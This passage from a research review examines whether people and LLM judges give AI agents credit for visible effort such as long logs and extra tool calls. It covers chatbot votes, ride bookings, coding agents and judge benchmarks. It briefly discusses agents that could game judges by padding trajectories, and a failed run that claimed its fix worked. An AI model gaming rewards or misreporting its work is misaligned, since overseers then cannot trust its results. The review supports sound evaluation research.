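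This is the main evidence against a simple rule that effort impresses people even when a machine does the work. It suggests that raters consider how hard the task should be for whoever is doing it. Kupor and colleagues (2014) similarly found that people observing human decisions preferred the amount of thought to match the difficulty of the choice. A rater who thinks a bug is easy for an agent might therefore read a long log as a sign of trouble. That reading would often be correct when comparing one agent's runs across many tasks, because failed runs are usually longer in such comparisons.

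Other studies of machines suggest the opposite. Tsekouras and colleagues (2022) found that users rated a recommendation program higher when they thought it had put in more effort. In a laboratory study by Tan and colleagues (2026), a chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting to answer. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the other two groups did, but ratings after 9 and 20 seconds did not differ.

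### The same chatbot answer, streamed or shown at once

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's own study tests how visible work affects votes that rank real models, although the models were answering questions, not writing software. It uses compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one or call them equal. The site reveals the models' names only afterwards.

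Normally both answers stream, meaning the text appears on screen as the model writes it. From March 2026, the site stored recent answers to save money. When a visitor typed a prompt that the same model had already answered, the server randomly chose whether to have the model write a new answer or replay a stored one. The developers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, but a fault shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer, so a replayed answer seemed to appear all at once.

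Visitors liked the replays much less. Among answers to the same prompt, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive (non-tied) vote by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). Differences in wording can't explain this, because Chen and colleagues had decisive votes on 265 stored texts in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once.

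Voters could also attach labels to their choice. When the identical text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. They may not have known that the delivery had influenced them, or they may have picked labels to justify a choice they had already made. Either way, someone who read only the votes and labels would conclude the text was worse.

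Part of the penalty for replays came from the contrast with an answer still in progress beside them, but replays did worse even when neither answer appeared to be in progress. Visitors could also give a single answer a thumbs-up, and did so for 5.6% of answers when both were new. The rate for a replay was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay.

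The effect on all conversations was much smaller than the effect on decisive votes, because most visitors didn't vote and many of those who did called a tie. A replay lowered the share of all answers that won a vote by 1.5 points, from 11.2%.

### Slower streaming earns no credit

The replay result could suggest that people reward slowness, so Chen and colleagues also tested cases where both answers streamed but one took longer than usual. A simple comparison would be misleading because slow answers often come from stronger models or harder questions. The researchers therefore used delays caused by congestion. If a model was slow for other visitors on the same day, its answers also took longer for reasons that had little to do with their content.

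Slower answers did not win detectably more or fewer votes. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the response time ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large reward for taking longer but not a small one. However, doubling the response time lowered the chance that a visitor asked a follow-up question by about 1.3 points, from 23.1%, and most of that drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

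The amount of text mattered more than the time. In the same data, an answer twice as long as its rival won about 10 points more often. The extra text may have impressed voters, but it may also have contained more useful information, and the study can't separate these explanations.

Visitors to compar:IA judge the streamed text itself, whereas a coding agent's log is a record of work on something else, more like Buell and Norton's list of airlines. Whether the streaming result applies to logs depends on why people preferred streamed text. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Voters may have inferred that more work went into an answer they saw unfold, or they may have found it easier to follow.

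Other experiments partly support the second reason. Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed people the same texts at different speeds, and a pace slightly faster than average reading got the highest quality ratings, though the effect was small. If easier reading explains the French votes, a log full of commands and test output probably won't get the same benefit. Chen and colleagues propose telling half of the readers that software sets the pace and that it doesn't depend on how much work the model did. If the preference came from an inference about effort, it should be weaker among those readers.

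The prompts in the replay study were also unusual, since a visitor could get a replay only by typing something that others had typed recently. Many were short questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the eligible answers. But the penalty also appeared with longer answers, at about 48 points for pairs of answers that averaged more than 1,500 characters.

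### Extra tool calls and extra messages in ride bookings

Votes on chatbot answers can't show how people react to tool calls, because the voters don't see any. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two full transcripts of the same task, including the tool calls, although the agents were booking taxis in Chinese for a simulated customer. The raters were employees and interns whose jobs included labelling data. They also saw the customer's situation and the grading criteria, but not the models' names or step counts.

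The raters were told that both agents had succeeded and were asked which was more efficient. They were to look only for unnecessary steps, such as redundant tool calls or avoidable exchanges with the customer, and to ignore politeness and style. They could also call a tie.

Han and colleagues used the answers to fit a score for each run:

$$U = s \times \lambda_{\text{tool}}^{\,e_{\text{tool}}} \times \lambda_{\text{turn}}^{\,e_{\text{turn}}}.$$

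Here $s$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The exponents are the numbers of excess tool calls and turns, meaning those above the task's reference numbers, which came from people who did the same booking themselves. A turn is a message from the agent to the customer. An agent that uses fewer calls or turns than the reference gets no bonus.

The fitted multipliers were 0.8838 for each excess tool call and 0.7829 for each excess turn. A successful run scores 1 if it has no excess, and $0.8838^3 \times 0.7829$, or about 0.54, if it has three excess tool calls and one excess turn. On a logarithmic scale, the penalty for an extra turn is about twice that for an extra tool call (90% interval 1.4 to 3.0 times).

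The same model predicts how often raters will prefer whichever of two runs has less excess. The table gives these predictions for pairs of runs that differ in only one kind of excess, counting a tie as half a vote.

| Excess in the longer run | Raters prefer the shorter run, extra tool calls | Raters prefer the shorter run, extra turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 56% |
| 5 | 65% | 77% |
| 10 | 77% | 92% |

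The predictions for tool calls did not hold up on new tasks. Han and colleagues tested the score on 75 pairs of runs where the rater had picked a winner. The score matched the rater's choice in 48 of the 53 pairs where the number of excess turns differed. In the other 22, only the tool calls differed, and the score matched 11 times, no better than chance. Raters had preferred the run with fewer calls in exactly half of those 22 pairs.

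Twenty-two pairs are too few to rule out a moderate preference. An even split in a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of preference for fewer calls anywhere between about 28% and 72%. The larger set of 320 votes used to fit the score suggests a mild dislike of extra calls, and neither set suggests that people generally reward them.

The raters weren't choosing at random when only the tool calls differed. A second rater judged 23 of these pairs and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.658). Where turns differed, they agreed on all 17 pairs they both judged. So they largely agreed about which extra calls were wasteful, which can't be determined from the number of calls alone.

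In the transcript of one successful run, the customer wanted a ride to a McDonald's, and the agent made five searches based on wrong guesses before using the destination it already had. Another agent might check the travel time to several pickup points before booking, which also adds tool calls but is useful to the customer. Detecting loops in coding logs poses a similar problem, because rereading a file can be aimless or sensible.

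This study provides little evidence about whether raters mistake effort for success, because the raters already knew that both runs had succeeded. Asking about efficiency also encourages raters to look for waste. If Han and colleagues had hidden the outcomes and asked which agent did a better job, the raters might have given the longer log more credit. Most pairs also had only one rater.

The weight on extra turns may not carry over to coding either. An extra turn in a ride booking usually means the customer has to answer another question, while a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls without asking the user anything. Han and colleagues suggest software engineering as a future test.

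### Games built by coding agents

In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare browser games that coding agents had built from a written description and reference images, starting from an empty folder. Participants played two games that different agents had built from the same description, then voted for the better one, a tie or "both bad". They didn't know which agent had built which game and never saw the logs, so their votes could reflect what an agent's work did for the game, but not how hard the agent appeared to work.

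The preference score below is an agent's estimated chance of beating an average opponent, and the functional score comes from automated tests of the game's rules. The last three columns divide the commands each agent used to check its work.

| Agent's model | Median tool calls | Median tokens (millions) | Functional score | Preference score | Type checks and unit tests | Builds and project tests | Browser checks |
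|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,067 | 162 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 8.4% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 921 | 122 | 59.4 | 69.2 | 11.2% | 76.8% | 11.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,045 | 202 | 59.8 | 25.9 | 63.5% | 17.7% | 16.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 692 | 70 | 51.2 | 35.8 | 63.4% | 15.2% | 21.1% |

Using more tokens did not reliably produce a game that people preferred. Kimi K3 used almost three times as many tokens as GLM-5.3 and had a lower preference score. Sol used a third more than Astra, and players rated their games similarly. But Sol and Astra both used more than GLM-5.3 and did much better.

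Bai and colleagues conclude that extra tokens raise preference only when agents spend them on testing the running game. About 90% of the two GPT agents' checks were full builds, project tests and browser checks. Kimi K3 mostly ran type checks and isolated unit tests, which can pass even if the game never appears on a screen.

But almost all of that 90% is builds and project tests. The two less popular agents, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, devoted a larger share of their checks to the browser and probably ran more browser checks in total. Multiplying each agent's share by its average number of checks per game gives about 28 browser checks for Kimi K3 and 25 for GLM-5.3, compared with 15 for Sol and 14 for Astra. So the conclusion depends on counting builds and project tests as live testing. It may still be right, since a project test can run large parts of a game, but the browser checks alone suggest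 the opposite.

There are also only four agents, each with a different model. The GPT models may be better at making games regardless of how they check them. Bai and colleagues don't report the number of votes or a margin of error for the preference scores, so the difference between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could be due to chance.

Players didn't clearly reward signs of work in the games themselves either. Kimi K3's games contained the most 3D content, with an average of 13 downloaded models and 60 basic shapes. Players preferred the other agents' games, which averaged less than one downloaded model and between 8 and 17 basic shapes. Every agent also used 20% to 30% fewer tool calls on builds that became playable than on builds that stalled.

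### What developers do while an agent works

Developers who use a coding agent every day can watch its log and step in. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. It first appeared in April 2026, and the figures here come from the larger September version. Nobody asked these developers to rate a run, so the data show only how they reacted.

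Users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. They objected much more often after the agent had finished, and about 46% of their messages corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The 46% is approximate because a language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched people's judgement of whether a message was an objection in 79% of the cases tested. Still, these developers don't seem to accept an agent's work just because they watched it being done.

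Many interruptions had little to do with long runs. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one Claude Code uses to finish planning and start work, although this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. The users had apparently read the plan and wanted to change it before the agent edited any code.

Most turns were also too short for anyone to become impatient. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, 90% took less than a minute and a half, and one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. The interruption rate is an average over all turns, so it can't show whether people become more suspicious as a run gets longer or more willing to let it finish.

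Developers kept about 59% of the code that agents produced. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, they kept 65%. These sessions also used about three times as many tokens per committed line as sessions where the developer and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's code may have been better suited to the task in these sessions, or that developers may have checked it less carefully, so the higher rate isn't clear evidence that developers give credit for visible work.

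The dataset probably makes developers look more satisfied than they are. If someone gives up on a session and discards everything, the log usually doesn't reach the public repository. The long, failed runs that annoyed people most are therefore most likely to be missing.

### Rating coding logs without knowing the outcome

*SWE-chat* also comes closest to having people rate coding logs. Two of its authors rated the overall success of 100 sessions on a scale of 0 to 100, using the full conversation and a summary of the tool calls. They ranked the 90 sessions they scored independently in a similar order (a correlation of 0.76) but agreed less on the exact scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement).

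These scores can't show whether a long log impressed the raters. The sessions had no hidden tests to compare the scores with, and the conversation often revealed the outcome, for example when the user wrote that a feature was still broken. Baumann and colleagues' instructions for automated scoring also count repeated failed approaches and unnecessary tool calls against a session. If the human raters followed similar instructions, they were looking for wasted work.

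Zhao and colleagues' annotators also read entire logs of Terminal-Bench runs, but they knew that every run had failed. None of the studies in this section showed people coding-agent logs with the outcome hidden and asked which run was better. Such a study may exist, but without one, any claim that raters give failing coding runs credit for visible work is an extrapolation from other kinds of work.

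A direct test would be fairly easy to set up from existing data, such as the 120 tasks with mixed outcomes among the GPT-5 runs that Huang reanalysed. Raters could choose the better of a resolved run and a failed run of the same task, without seeing the test results. One group would see only the final code changes, and another would also see the logs. If the second group chose the longer run more often than the first, raters would be giving credit for visible work.

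The researchers would need some pairs in which the failed run was longer and some in which it was shorter. GPT-5's resolved runs tended to cost more than its failed ones on these tasks, so without both kinds of pairs, raters who only counted tool calls could look like good judges of code.

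## Whether automated judges reward extra tool calls

People can't read every trajectory, so developers often use models as automated judges. These judges pick the best of several runs, choose runs for a new model to imitate, supply rewards in reinforcement learning, and score agents on tasks that have no tests.

Some automated judges seem to reward needless tool calls, but the study that describes this covers tasks outside coding and doesn't report how often it happens. In coding, judges that compare successful runs tend to score the tidier one higher. Judges also accept failed work, a weakness that is better documented.

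### Tool-use runs matched for length

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair are for the same task with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. The agents answer requests by calling outside tools and services rather than working on software.

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by various models, 22% are runs with deliberate small changes, and 8% are runs in which a program inserted a specific error, such as repeating a failed call. Three models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median score determined whether it could be the better or the worse half of a pair. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs and largely agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task), but these figures don't measure how well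 people agreed with the models that produced the labels.

Wang and colleagues also balanced the pairs by length and by the share of text that came from tools. In tasks where the tools were irrelevant or unavailable, the better trajectories averaged 1,363 tokens and the worse ones 1,358. In tasks about recovering from errors, the averages were 4,545 and 4,462. In safety tasks, however, the worse trajectories were almost twice as long. In the other categories, a judge that always picked the longer trajectory would probably do little better than chance. This makes the benchmark a fairer test of judgement, but its accuracy scores can't be used to measure how strongly a judge favours length.

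The best of the 21 judges, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% across the categories, and the worst averaged 50.67%, about the same as chance. Several judges fell below chance on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, but few pairs can have been that long, because the longest single trajectory had 29,622 tokens.

Wang and colleagues then examined the judges' mistakes and found two ways they tended to reward visible work. When a task needed no tools, judges often marked down a direct answer and preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls. The researchers call this effort bias and warn that agents could exploit it by padding their trajectories with irrelevant calls. In the error-recovery tasks, judges tended to credit a retry even when the agent had only repeated the failed call, like the identical retries described earlier.

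Both patterns are qualitative observations, and the accuracy scores only put an upper limit on how common they are. The best judge in each category chose the wrong trajectory in about a quarter of the pairs, but those errors include other problems, such as accepting invented tool results. The same benchmark has evidence against a general preference for extra calls. Redundant calls and incomplete work were the main flaws in the rejected planning trajectories, and Qwen-Plus picked the better trajectory in 68% to 85% of the planning pairs.

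### A padding test without results for agents

A more direct test would add useless steps to a correct trajectory and ask a judge to choose between the two versions. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines this test. A program appends repeated steps to the trajectory, presents the two versions in both orders, and counts how often the judge prefers the longer one. But the paper reports no results for trajectories.

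It does report results for a similar test on written answers, where the program pads an answer by repeating some of its sentences at the end. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 comparisons in English, 7 of 40 in Arabic, 7 of 40 in Swahili and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The differences between languages are very uncertain because there were only ten original answers per language.

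These rates may understate the problem for agents, because a repeated search or test run can look like careful work and so be harder to spot than a repeated sentence. BabelJudge's overall score for written answers is also lenient, because it includes no penalty for this bias unless the judge prefers padding more than half the time.

### Some judges prefer long answers and others don't

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of written answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The score below is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one.

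| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, so its preference could be chance. Three of the judges clearly preferred the longer answer, which contradicts the claim in one of the paper's summaries that all five preferred shorter answers.

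In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. They differed mainly in how they treated extra text that added little. Soumik didn't test trajectories, but if the same holds for them, replacing one judge with another could change whether padding a trajectory improves its rating.

Soumik also asked the judge to score each answer against a rubric, reason step by step, and compare the answers in both orders. Agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gains don't show that length influenced the judges less, because human voters may also prefer longer answers, as visitors to the French chatbot site did.

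### Judges that accept failed runs

A judge can also credit failing runs because it doesn't detect the failures. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias. They gave judges about 1,300 runs, with screenshots of each step, from VisualWebArena and OSWorld, two benchmarks of web and desktop tasks.

They also tested a two-step remedy. The judge first sees only the task and the starting screen, and describes what a good run should do. It then reads the whole run and grades it using that description.

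| Judge | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Failures caught, two steps | Successes accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 96% | 51% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 96% | 65% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% | 87% | 85% |

According to the paper's text, every judge caught at least about 50% of failures, but several judges in its main table caught fewer. GPT-5, the best judge, still missed 22%. Taking the majority verdict of several samples barely helped, because the judges tended to make the same mistake each time.

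The two-step method caught more failures with every judge in the table but also rejected a few more successes. It also helped when a judge supervised an agent during a run. On VisualWebArena, an agent completed 45% of tasks without a judge, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with a two-step judge.

Agreement bias leads a judge to accept nearly every run, including short failures, so it is distinct from a preference for long runs. But it can make that preference more harmful. If a judge rates both a failed run and a successful one as successes, it has to choose between them on other grounds, and a judge that favors visible effort may then pick the failed run.

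*ARE* (2025) found a similar problem on 450 labelled runs by general-purpose assistants. Of the runs that an ordinary judge accepted, 47% were failures, compared with 1% of those accepted by a verifier built to check the agent's actions against a known correct solution. Such a verifier would be harder to use on coding tasks, because most of them have many correct solutions.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three coding judges on patches from 35 published sets of SWE-bench Verified results, covering 250 tasks. The judges accepted failed patches more often when stronger agents had written them, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. A follow-up with eight OpenHands configurations on the same tasks found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.944 between an agent's ability and the rate at which judges accepted its failed patches.

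These judges saw only the patches, so the number of tool calls can't have influenced them. Hiding the log removes one sign of the agent's effort but doesn't make a judge reliable. Li also randomly showed or hid the agent's closing message, which had no detectable effect on how often judges accepted failed patches.

Stronger agents' wrong patches may simply look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges give too much weight to clear names, tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little to what the code does when it runs.

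### Direct comparisons of coding runs

Automated judges that read the log of a coding run use it in their judgments. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes a model trained to predict whether a run succeeded, which then picked one of 26 runs on each SWE-bench Verified task. It picked a successful run on 42.8% of tasks when given both the patch and the log, but on only 37.6% when given the patch alone. A perfect judge would have reached 64.4%.

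*R2E-Gym* presents this as a weakness, because the judge relies on clues such as the agent's thoughts instead of checking the code. In one failed run that the judge accepted, it attended most to the agent's statements that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. Still, the log improved the judge's choices overall, so it contained useful evidence as well as misleading claims. The experiment didn't test whether the number of tool calls mattered.

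*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* examines the number of tool calls in 383 runs where agents explored a codebase without changing it. Three judge models rated whether the agent had stopped at a suitable point. Runs with more tool calls got somewhat higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.258, so the count alone accounted for about 7% of the variation. After controls for the model, task, codebase and instructions, it explained another 0.2%. Most of the raw correlation seems to come from differences between models and tasks, though the controls also remove much of the variation in length, so the analysis could have missed a small preference for longer runs.

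Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, compared successful coding runs on the same task. They scored each run on the structure of its log. A run scores higher if, for example, the agent narrows its search, does what it says it will do, and changes its approach after an error. The score doesn't count steps directly. For 300 tasks, they paired runs with high, middle and low scores and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and five software-engineering students which run in each pair was better.

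Among pairs where the verdict didn't depend on the order of presentation, Sonnet 5 preferred the higher-scoring run in 75.4% and the students did in 78.7%. When a high-scoring run faced a low-scoring one, the figures were 81.1% and 85.2%. In one such pair, the high-scoring run took 36 steps, while the other took 73 and repeatedly interrupted commands or killed processes. Li and colleagues don't report how often the preferred run was the shorter one.

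These results don't show what judges do without guidance, because the instructions asked them to consider how efficiently the agent explored the code. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) uses a similar prompt to compare two successful coding runs, with "Fewer wasted steps" as the first criterion. Its judges, like the people who rated ride bookings, were looking for waste in work that had already succeeded.

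A test of effort bias in coding would need to include failed runs and report how often judges preferred a longer failed run to a shorter successful one. The 26 runs per task in *R2E-Gym* could provide suitable pairs.

### What happens when judges choose the training data

Li and colleagues also tested how the method of selecting runs affects what an agent learns from them. They trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 successful runs each, changing only how they chose the runs, and tested the copies on SWE-bench Verified.

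| Training runs | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Lowest structure scores | 21.8% |
| Highest structure scores | 27.6% |
| High structure scores, with lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o's choices | 28.4% |

Choosing the shortest runs didn't help. Most of the gain from the structure score remained after matching for length, so it didn't come mainly from shorter examples. Using GPT-4o as the judge gave the best result, but it beat random selection by only 18 of 500 tasks, and Li and colleagues trained each version once.

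The choice of examples also affected how long the new agents worked. The model trained on the highest-scoring runs averaged 50.7 steps, compared with 57.6 for the random set and 63.5 for the lowest-scoring runs. Training on GPT-4o's choices also led to more resolved tasks in this experiment, but the results suggest that using a judge that favoured disorganised runs could produce an agent that works longer and resolves fewer tasks.

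Judges may score long runs differently. Only 38,382 of 155,144 successful runs met the requirements for training, which included a limit of 32,768 tokens. If most of the others exceeded that limit, many ordinary coding logs are in the length range where several judges in Plan-RewardBench did worse than chance.

### Asking the judge to check each step

Changing the judge's instructions can make it detect a wasted call. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where a script handled every case correctly, then inserted one fault at a time. In 50 runs, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, but gave the same final reply.

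A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, shown every step, flagged 6 of the 50 faulty runs when asked only whether the reply was right. When told to check each step, it flagged all 50 and none of 100 correct runs. The faulty runs made a redundant call and also skipped a policy check, so the judge may have reacted more to the skipped check than to the redundant call.

Telling a judge to check each step doesn't work for every judge or every fault. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge given this instruction flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all the correct ones. The Qwen judge rarely compared the final reply with the evidence. It always caught one invented promise, but caught three others only once in 42 runs.

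The step-checking judge did less well on natural mistakes. When the Qwen model handled 60 cases itself, automatic checks found problems in 13, and the judge flagged only 6 of them. The seven it missed had all stopped too early and ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The judge also penalised repetition. Of the 47 runs that passed the checks, it flagged 4, and each of those 4 contained a repeated call.

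### Rewarding the outcome before efficiency

A reliable test can prevent a judge from choosing a failed run because it looks thorough. But a reward based only on passing the test is the same for a success with five tool calls as for one with sixty. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that training can then reinforce needlessly long runs that succeed.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) adds a small charge for tool calls, but only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer gets −1. A correct answer with $n$ tool calls gets

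$$1 - 0.05 \times \min(n, 16).$$

A correct answer therefore earns at least 0.2, more than any wrong answer, however short. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its average tool-call turns from 6.83 to 2.77 while keeping comparable accuracy. Similarly, the ride-booking score described earlier gives a failed run zero, however efficient it was.

The size of the penalty would need to be chosen carefully for coding, where runs are much longer and extra checks can be useful. Under this formula, an agent with a 60% chance of success after ten calls benefits from another call only if it raises that chance by at least about 2 percentage points. Many useful file reads might not raise it that much on their own.

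When the benchmark's hidden tests aren't available, agents can write tests to use alongside a judge. In *R2E-Gym*, the judge shortlists runs, the generated tests rank the shortlist, and the judge's score breaks ties. This method picked a successful run on 51.0% of tasks, compared with 43.7% for tests alone and 42.8% for the judge alone. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also reports that generated tests and a judge's rubric can work better together than separately.

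Generated tests have their own errors. On most tasks in *R2E-Gym*, fewer than 20% of the tests could distinguish the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.
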